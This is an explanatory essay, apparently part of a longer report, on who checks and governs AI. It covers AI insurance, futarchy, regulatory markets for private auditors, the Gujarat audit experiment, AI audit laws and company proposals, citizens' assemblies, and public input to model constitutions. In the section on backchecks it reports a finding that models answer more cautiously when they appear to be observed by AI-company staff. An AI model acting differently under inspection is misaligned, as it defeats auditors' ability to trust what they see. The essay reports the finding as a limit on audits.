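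Insurers have been cautious about AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for some of its policies. By contrast, Armilla sells cover through the Lloyd's market in London for losses when an AI system performs badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, tests AI agents against its own standard and offers insurance to companies whose agents pass.

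These policies mostly cover ordinary commercial losses, but the largest developers need far more insurance. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested a way around the problem of firms that can't pay. If an AI system does modest harm through a fault that could have caused a catastrophe, courts could add punitive damages for the larger risk while the company is still solvent. This would give developers a reason to fix such faults early. But juries would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and the proposal does nothing about dangers that don't cause smaller harms first.

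Cristian Trout, an AI insurance researcher, has proposed a scheme modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law, in which AI developers would be strictly liable up to a limit and required to carry insurance. A shared second layer of coverage would be harder to set up for AI than it was for nuclear reactors because fewer companies would split the cost. A $15 billion layer costs $158 million per reactor when divided among 95 reactors, but would cost $3 billion per company if divided among five AI companies.

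### Vote on values, bet on beliefs

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed using markets to choose the policies themselves. Under the basic rule in his *Futarchy*, a proposal becomes law when betting-market prices clearly indicate that it would raise national welfare. Elected representatives would define welfare and oversee its measurement, and speculators would predict which policies increase it.

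Suppose the legislature scores welfare from 0 to 1 and is considering whether to license a technology. In one market, traders buy and sell an asset that will pay the eventual score in dollars, but trades are void unless the government grants the licence. In a second market for the same asset, trades are void unless the government refuses. If the asset consistently sells for 62 cents in the first market and 58 cents in the second, traders expect more welfare with the licence, and the government grants it. Anyone who thinks the prices are wrong can profit by correcting them.

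*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) cites good results from existing betting markets. They were closer to the result than major polls in 451 of 596 comparisons over American presidential elections, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of printer sales in six cases out of eight. These bets paid out fairly soon, on results that nobody disputed. A bet on national welfare over several decades would pay out much later, on a result that some people would dispute.

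The harder problem is the score. Hanson suggests starting from gross domestic product (GDP) and perhaps adding lifespan, leisure, the environment and happiness. One of his simple versions adds up the square roots of different groups' incomes, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to a poorer group. The choice of formula can decide the policy, as in this invented case of two regions:

| | Income of region A | Income of region B | Total income | Sum of square roots |
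|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present policy | 100 | 25 | 125 | 15 |
| New policy | 121 | 9 | 130 | 14 |

Traders who fully agree about the effects would approve the new policy under one formula and reject it under the other. The legislature would also have to decide how much weight to give foreigners, animals and people not yet born. Representatives might even write a policy into the score, for example by adding a large bonus if a certain road is built. Hanson suggests courts could forbid this, and says at worst the system would become something like ordinary democracy.

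The writer Sunil Suri asked whether people could agree on one value. Hanson replies in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* that any consistent set of decisions implies a single scale of value, so every system faces the same demand. But majority preferences can run in a circle, as Condorcet showed, so a divided public may not be consistent. It can still make decisions, as when legislators supported old-age insurance for opposite reasons without having to write down a common scale. If voters had to choose only one weight, such as how much income to give up for a longer life, the median voter's choice might prevail. With a dozen weights, majority preferences could run in a circle again.

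Futarchy would be useful where people already share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. Hanson's example is a central bank, since most people want low inflation, low unemployment and steady growth. For disputes about embryos or reactors, futarchy needs more agreement beforehand than any of the other mechanisms, because people must first specify the values it should serve, which those disputes make very hard to do.

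### Should everything have a price?

Hanson helped design a market for the US Defense Department that would have predicted political events in the Middle East. The department cancelled it in July 2003, after critics called it "terrorism futures". Many of them objected to people making money from violent deaths, however accurate the forecasts might be.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes a general version of this objection in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argues that people value different things in different ways. They use commodities, respect persons, and may treasure a place for its history. Pricing all of these by what buyers would pay treats them all as things to use. It also treats people as consumers, who needn't explain what they want, even though public decisions require citizens to give one another reasons.

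Markets also give more influence to people with more money. Suppose a waste site must go near one of two towns whose residents dread it equally. Each resident of the rich town would pay $5,000 to keep it away, while each resident of the poor town could afford only $500. An auction sends the waste to the poor town. Economists often reply, as Shavell and Louis Kaplow did in 1994, that governments should reduce inequality through taxes and benefits rather than by distorting each safety decision. The poor town might also prefer the site with generous compensation to having neither. Both replies are reasonable if somebody actually pays, but a project can pass a standard cost-benefit test as long as the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do.

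In a 1997 *New York Times* article, the political philosopher Michael Sandel objected that emissions trading removes the stigma from pollution by selling permits for it. He argued that a fine expresses a judgment that someone has done wrong, while a fee is just a price. There is some evidence that people respond to the difference. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that when day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra child care.

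Shavell and Stavins were among those who wrote to the newspaper in reply. One good answer to Sandel is that conventional rules also permit pollution up to a limit, and charge nothing for it. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Sandel accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that emitting carbon dioxide is not wrong in itself, since everyone does it by breathing, but he still worried that rich countries could avoid changing their own habits by paying others to cut emissions. His objection seems weak for sulphur, where the aim was to reduce total emissions and few people thought each ton was wrong in itself. It is much stronger where people object to the act itself, as some do to destroying embryos, and for them putting a price on the act would make matters worse.

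Offering people money to accept a risk can make them less willing to accept it. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village under consideration as a nuclear waste site. Just over half said they would accept the waste. When the researchers added an offer of several thousand dollars a year for each resident, support fell to about a quarter. They found little evidence that the money had made the site seem more dangerous, and concluded that many residents had been willing to accept the waste as a civic duty and did not want to be paid for it. More residents might have accepted a real offer than a hypothetical one, but a government that begins by offering money could lose some of the consent it already has.

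## Can private auditors and licensed private regulators do the checking?

Insurers can reward careful companies only if they can identify them, which is also difficult for regulators. To inspect an AI company, a government needs people who understand the company's models, and most of those people work for AI companies. One answer is for private firms to do the inspections under government oversight.

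### A market for regulators

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a full version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Hadfield is a legal scholar. Clark was then at OpenAI and now works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a scheme would cover.

In a regulatory market, the government first sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several businesses or charities as private regulators if they can show that their methods achieve those outcomes. Every company in the industry must hire one of them. The regulator can write rules, inspect its clients and fine them. A company that finds its regulator slow or expensive can switch to another. The government audits the regulators and can suspend or revoke the licence of any that fails to achieve the required outcomes.

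Private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and convenience, while licensing maintains the quality of their work. Clark and Hadfield hope that competition will also attract investors to new methods of regulation. A regulator of self-driving cars, for example, might collect data from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving before anyone crashes.

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, say licensed private regulators would fix two problems. The first is that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, so they have mostly left the details to private standards bodies. The second is that the engineers on those bodies' committees mostly work for the companies that will use the standards, and voters can't remove them. Outsiders may also have to pay a lot to read the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI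 standards and had to agree not to share them.

### What the government still has to decide

In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body in Philadelphia, developed safety standards for steamboat boilers. Hadfield and Clark think it could safely do this without democratic oversight because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. People agree much less about what AI should do, so a government that sets outcomes for AI has to make value judgments.

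Suppose a rule requires hiring software to be fair, and 60 of 100 applicants from group A are qualified, but only 40 of 100 from group B. If fairness means selecting everyone who is qualified and no one else, the software selects 60 from A and 40 from B. If fairness means selecting the same share of each group, software filling the same 100 places must select 50 from each, so it turns away ten qualified people from A and takes ten unqualified people from B. The government can choose between these definitions, or it can require "fairness" and let each private regulator choose. If it leaves the choice to the regulators, private firms again make the decision that Hadfield and Clark wanted to return to the public.

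Even a precise numerical standard can leave the main value judgment open. A Chinese standard for generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. These thresholds are easy to apply once someone has decided which questions the model should refuse and which it should answer.

Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example concerns the risk that terrorists could use an AI model to make biological weapons. The government would license firms to red-team models, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses. A firm would get a licence only if its work justified "high confidence" that terrorists could not use a model this way. A group of experts would decide what counts as high confidence. Like "a margin of safety", "high confidence" is abstract wording, so agreeing on it would leave the experts to decide how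 much risk the public should bear.

The scheme is also harder to apply to rare catastrophes, because the government can't judge private regulators by their results. Officials can compare regulators by counting their clients' car crashes, but they can't count attacks with biological weapons that never happened, and a single successful attack would be too many. The government has to judge a regulator's methods instead, which takes much of the expertise the scheme was meant to let it do without. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit experts, though perhaps fewer.

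The scheme lets governments with different values use the same regulators. Suppose seven firms check facial recognition software for bias, some by examining the training data, some by testing the results, and one by asking a jury of ordinary people. A country that distrusts juries can refuse to license the firm that uses one. A software company can choose a regulator licensed in every country where it wants to sell.

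### Would regulators compete to be lenient?

Companies in this market choose their regulator and may prefer one that overlooks faults. Suppose a private regulator has ten clients, each paying $1 million a year, and discovers a serious fault at one of them. If it reports the fault, it loses that client's $1 million. If it hides the fault and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all $10 million. Hiding the fault is therefore more profitable on average unless the government would catch it more than one time in ten. A regulator with only two clients has less to lose, so the government would have to catch it more than half the time to deter it.

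Hadfield and Clark concede that an industry with two or three companies could hardly support a competitive market of regulators. This is a particular problem for frontier AI, which only a handful of companies develop. For larger industries, Hadfield and Clark point out that a government could watch five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies, and that regulators would have a reason to expose rivals who cheat. They also say the scheme fails if the government is unwilling to revoke licences.

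*Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to study how a government should pay private regulators. In its model, paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire. Companies behave well when regulators are alert, so alert regulators catch nothing, earn nothing and stop investing in better methods. It works better in the model to pay regulators regularly and withhold the money when the government finds that they missed something. This requires the government to have its own way of finding out what they missed.

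### An experiment in Gujarat

Researchers have tested a similar arrangement on real auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution board. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The High Court created the system in 1996 and added safeguards that look strict. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, may not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for false reports.

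*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that nobody trusted these audits. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 for a typical textile plant. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

With the pollution board's help, the researchers took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

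- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

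Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a factory that barely complied attracted less attention than one with very low readings. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, to about 6%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

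About six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories under the new rules was also lower, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from honest reports because the board saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst polluters.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without backchecks, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. Without random assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. And random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

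This evidence is unusually good because it comes from a randomised trial that measured the effects on pollution itself. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries. One reason to expect trouble with AI is that nobody can test whether a model is dangerous as reliably as engineers can measure smoke from a chimney, where a second engineer can repeat the measurement and get a comparable number.

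### Enron and the rating agencies

The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen's clients left, and the firm collapsed in 2002.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, supervises it. Three former SEC chairmen wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. A committee of each company's directors now hires the auditor, but the company still pays for the audit.

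The oversight board's inspectors reported that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Those figures overstate how common the problem is, because inspectors choose many of the riskier audits, but they still show that auditors need oversight. The inspectors can be compromised too. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, hired people from the board and used leaked information about which of its audits the board planned to inspect. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

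Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the seller of the bond usually pays for the grade. American financial rules used these grades to define what banks and other institutions could safely hold, so the agencies acted partly as regulators. Before 2008 they gave top grades to thousands of securities built from risky mortgages. According to the federal commission that investigated the financial crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that grade.

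Some of this was honest error, since many people wrongly expected house prices to keep rising. But Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency whose internal monitoring team judged securities more accurately than the team that dealt with business. Hadfield and Clark blame the lack of government oversight and the agencies' protection from lawsuits. They draw a similar warning from the American aviation regulator's weak supervision of Boeing. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities, much as the researchers had assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law only ordered a study of the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

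Clark and Hadfield were more encouraged by the private firms that certify medical devices, but the record of those firms is also mixed. A German firm certified the quality controls of PIP, a French maker of breast implants that was secretly using industrial silicone until inspectors caught it in 2010.

### The first AI audit laws

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first American law requiring AI companies to hire outside auditors. The bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). It goes further than the AI safety laws of California and New York, which don't require audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

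The audit rule covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide, each company must publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and explains how it will stay within them. From 1 January 2028, it must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law. The auditor must have relevant expertise and avoid specified conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

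The company writes its own framework, so an auditor may find that it kept all its promises without asking whether those promises make people safe enough. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The larger amount is 0.6% of the revenue at which the audit rule begins to apply.

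California has started by regulating the auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the measures, describes two California laws from 2026. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups that will develop standards for "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Together the laws resemble the licensing half of Clark and Hadfield's scheme, but as the Coalition describes them, they don't require developers to hire an auditor or verifier. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how to license such auditors, and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

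Illinois requires companies to be audited but does not license the auditors. California has a register of auditors, but audits there are optional. A company operating in both states might end up with something close to a regulatory market, although neither legislature intended to create one.

### Proposals from Congress and the companies

The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would place outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, and it will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it before then.

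Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the proposal, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) object in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that FINRA works only because it enforces laws that Congress passed and because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. AI has no equivalent law or agency. They also cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under SEC supervision.

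Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026 to verify that companies were slowing down. They would work inside Anthropic with about as much access as its own risk teams have, and could publish their findings. The company could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI has also called for evaluators to have editorial independence, according to an opinion article in the Financial Express. The article's author wants an independent security expert to decide what to withhold, and the published version to explain any redactions and record any serious disagreement.

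Anthropic also shared a draft federal bill privately with legislators. After it leaked, critics objected that it would override state laws on disclosure and evaluation, let companies pay their own evaluators, and set a standard for blocking dangerous models that nobody would ever meet. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the company has promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

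1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on a timetable (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors may start work before the standards exist.

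### Who picks, pays and publishes

| Scheme | Who picks and pays the auditor | What standard applies | Who reports the findings | Who can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers assign at random; a central pool pays | State pollution limits | Auditor, to the state | State pollution board |
| Regulatory market | Company, from a licensed list | Outcomes the government sets | Depends on the licence | Depends on the powers the government grants |
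| Illinois | Company | The law and the company's own framework | Company, in redacted form | Company; the state can fine it |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Company invites them | None agreed yet | Evaluator, after company redactions | Company |
| White House Accord | Company | The company's own controls | Auditor, to a board committee | Company |

In the three AI schemes adopted or promised so far, the company chooses its auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment. None of the three uses government-licensed auditors. The schemes could copy the experiment fairly easily by charging developers a fee and having a public body use the money to pay auditors it assigns. With so few developers, random assignment would matter less than it did among 473 factories, but it would still stop a company from dismissing an auditor who found a problem.

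Backchecks would be harder to copy. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit, so two competent auditors could test the same model differently and honestly disagree. Models may also behave differently under inspection. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that models gave more cautious answers when they appeared to be dealing with an AI company's employees, though the effect was small on average. Similarly, auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a factory manager could turn on the pollution controls for the day. This is one reason the backchecks were unannounced.

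### The case for audits and the warnings

The basic argument for AI audits is good. Most AI companies now report on themselves, and outsiders have less reason to hide faults and may notice different ones. The Transparency Coalition adds that auditors stake their reputations on their work, noting that the Enron scandal destroyed Arthur Andersen. But Andersen had the same reputation to protect when it approved Enron's accounts. The threat of disgrace works only if auditors expect others to discover their mistakes, and a dangerous fault in an AI model may stay hidden longer than a bankruptcy.

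Cooley, which advises companies on audits, says an audit can reassure customers and reveal weaknesses early, but warns clients that regulators and opposing lawyers may use the report to find a company's failings. A company that heeds this warning has a reason to prefer an auditor who writes down as little as possible.

Embedded evaluators can grow too close to the staff they assess. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to Friday drinks end up as friends of the people they should criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than documents, and it is hard to have that access without getting to know the staff. Rotating the evaluators might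 help a little, but Gujarat rotated its auditors every three years and that alone did not keep them honest.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, warns about "regulatory moats", or rules so expensive to follow that they protect large companies from new competitors. It adds that the industry's proposals deal mostly with catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. An audit that covers only biological weapons and cyberattacks would do little for someone who loses a job offer because of a biased program. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), CDT observes that people disagree about which AI risks matter most. Choosing what an auditor looks for is therefore a value judgment, and the companies have largely made that judgment in their own proposals.

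Wide support for outside audits may itself be an incompletely theorized agreement. A company may want an audit to reassure customers, while a critic may want one to expose the company. Both can support "independent" auditors until someone has to decide who hires the auditors and what the auditors may publish.

Miranda Bogen of CDT argues that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour unless somebody can act on what they find. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution where the state could punish the polluters, which supports her argument. The American government has shown that it can stop an AI release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The department didn't need an auditor's report to impose it, and neither the Illinois law nor the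 White House Accord would require the government to act if an auditor reported a dangerous model.

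## Does asking the public produce a decision?

AI companies could ask the public what auditors should look for instead of deciding themselves, and governments could ask about their own hard choices. Polls are a cheap way to ask, but most people have had little reason to form a view on the genetics of maize or the duties of a chatbot. A citizens' assembly gives a small group of people time to study a question before they answer it.

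### How a citizens' assembly works

The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* defines a citizens' assembly as a group of people, chosen by random sampling to reflect the wider population, who explore an issue and recommend policy. Organisers typically write to thousands of randomly chosen households. Few people reply, so they hold a second lottery among the volunteers, weighted to match the country on traits such as age, sex and region. Experts and campaigners from different sides then present evidence. Members discuss it in small groups, with facilitators who stop anyone from dominating, and finish with a vote or a written report. The second lottery can't correct for every difference, since people who give up several weekends to discuss policy are probably unusual in other ways.

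The organisers of an assembly may hope to find a recommendation that people with different values can all accept. They may expect members to change their minds as they learn more, or they may want to give the eventual decision more legitimacy. An assembly can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others. For example, even if all the members come to agree, people who did not take part may see no reason to follow them.

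### Denmark's lay panels

The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had set up, developed the consensus conference in the 1980s to find common ground. According to the encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences*, organisers start several months before parliament has to deal with a technology, and a panel of citizens tries to write recommendations that all its members can endorse. The panel has about fifteen members, who spend two weekends learning about the subject, write their own questions and help choose the experts who will answer them. After questioning the experts in public for a day or two, they withdraw to write their report.

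The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament later decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme. According to Participedia, an online database of public participation, more than 20 conferences took place before the government dissolved the board in 2011 and a private foundation continued its work. Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of parliament for *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, and concluded that such conferences can help existing decision-makers but not replace them.

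Requiring a report that everyone can endorse also encourages the vague wording that Sunstein described, which leaves parliament to decide the hard question.

### GM Nation?

In 2003 the British government paid for a national debate, called GM Nation?, before deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. The Open University describes six regional events followed by an estimated 400 to 700 local meetings that anybody could attend. People returned 36,557 feedback forms. According to GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, 54% of respondents said they never wanted to see the crops grown in the UK, and only 2% found them acceptable in any circumstances.

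Anyone could fill in a form, so people with strong views were more likely to do so. The organisers expected this and recruited ten groups of people who had not taken part, to find out whether a "silent majority" thought differently. The groups met twice, two weeks apart, and looked into the subject in between. They began less hostile and less certain than the people who sent in forms. By the second meeting they were more open to some benefits, especially in medicine, but more worried about the risks.

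Independent evaluators commissioned a survey after the debate ended. It found 36% of people against GM food, 13% in favour and about two in five neither, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The survey and the forms asked different questions, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable. But 85% of those surveyed thought too little was known about long-term health effects to make a decision yet. According to GMWatch, Nick Pidgeon, one of the evaluators, told reporters that the debate had accurately reflected how widespread concern was but had probably overstated outright opposition.

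The British government held a public debate on GM crops without saying what it would do with the results. The organisers had to fight for more time and a bigger budget. Michael Meacher, who was environment minister when the debate began, later told The Open University that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate". In March 2004 ministers announced that they saw no scientific case for a general ban, and approved one GM maize with conditions. Its maker, Bayer, gave up on the crop within weeks and blamed the conditions.

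### Ninety-nine citizens and a referendum

In 1983, the Eighth Amendment to Ireland's constitution gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's (Carolan 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). In practice, it ruled out nearly all abortions. Irish politicians had avoided the subject for years, and in 2016 parliament referred it to an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court judge.

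Over five weekends, the members heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists, campaigners and women affected by the law, then voted. South East Radio's *Citizens Assembly Recommends 8th Amendment Referendum* reported that over 87% voted not to keep the amendment in full. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that 57% preferred letting parliament decide the law on abortion to writing new rules into the constitution. In a later ballot, 64% supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, though most of them wanted a time limit.

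The recommendations were not binding. A parliamentary committee examined them and accepted the first by 15 votes to 3, with two abstentions (The Irish Times' *Eighth Amendment committee accepts Citizens’ Assembly vote*). Parliament then put the repeal to a referendum, and voters approved it in May 2018 by 66% to 34%. A law passed that December allows abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

The assembly was not solely responsible for the outcome, since polls in 2016 had already found that most voters wanted a looser law, though many only wanted exceptions for cases such as rape. It probably showed politicians that ordinary people who studied the question would go further than they had assumed. It did not win over the losing side. Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government* reports that the Pro Life Campaign called it a "farce" that had abandoned any pretence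 of balance. Opponents of abortion could reject the assembly entirely, but they would have found it much harder to claim that the country had not been asked.

### Do people change their minds?

GM Nation's recruited groups changed their views, but there was no comparison group to show how much of the change came from the discussions. The American political scientist James Fishkin, who invented a form of assembly called the deliberative poll, tested the effect of discussion in 2019. More than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Another 844 voters stayed at home and answered the same questions before and after the weekend.

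Democrats and Republicans began extremely far apart on 26 of the policy proposals. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that the parties moved closer on 22 of these, significantly on 19, while the comparison group hardly changed. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago that helped run the experiment, reports in *America in One Room* that positive feelings towards the other party also rose, by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans.

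PolicyEd, an educational website, says the participants largely returned to their old views but remained more involved in civic life. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again about a year later and still found significant differences in how they intended to vote (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*).

This is good evidence that a well-run weekend can bring opponents closer. But it is hard to say which opinion a government should follow if the same people think one thing on Sunday and another a year later. On questions of fact, defenders can reasonably argue that the Sunday opinion is better informed, just as a jury's verdict deserves more weight than what the jurors would have guessed from the newspapers. That argument is weaker on questions of value, where someone who drifts back to her old view may have remembered what she cares about.

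### Principles for an AI model

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 Americans to help write such a list. The participants reflected the adult population by age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI (Huang, Liao et al., 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants voted on one another's statements on a website, and could add their own after voting on at least 30. They received no expert briefings and held no discussions, so the process was closer to an open-ended survey than to a citizens' assembly.

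The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant or offensive statements, leaving 275. Software sorted the participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. They kept the best-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the pass mark at about 0.72. Here are two invented statements, with the smaller group as a third of the participants:

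| Statement | Agree in larger group | Agree in smaller group | Agree overall | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 70% | 90% | 0.70 | No |
| B | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |

Statement A is more popular but fails because too many people in the smaller group reject it. This partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. But the process still doesn't protect a minority too small or scattered to form its own group. If 5% of each group rejects a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.90 and passes easily.

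About half the concepts in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did about as well at mathematics and language.

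The method finds common ground by leaving out whatever people disagree about. The statements excluded in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* include one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask how to trade off conflicting principles and left that to the model. The public constitution, like Bozeman's list of public values, therefore leaves out the hard comparisons between values.

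Anthropic later added a disability rights principle from this research to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Its new constitution of January 2026, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), seems to draw less on public input. It credits several Claude models as authors and acknowledges colleagues and external reviewers.

### Has any of it bound anyone?

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger role for public opinion in revising the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some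 changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers considered dangers such as mass manipulation, which participants judging single answers had no reason to think about. OpenAI did not check with the participants that its final proposals matched what they meant.

In November 2025 Stanford ran a deliberative poll on AI agents for Meta, Microsoft and four other companies, with 503 people in the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks but became more open to it if users had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls the poll an important step but does not promise to act on any of the findings.

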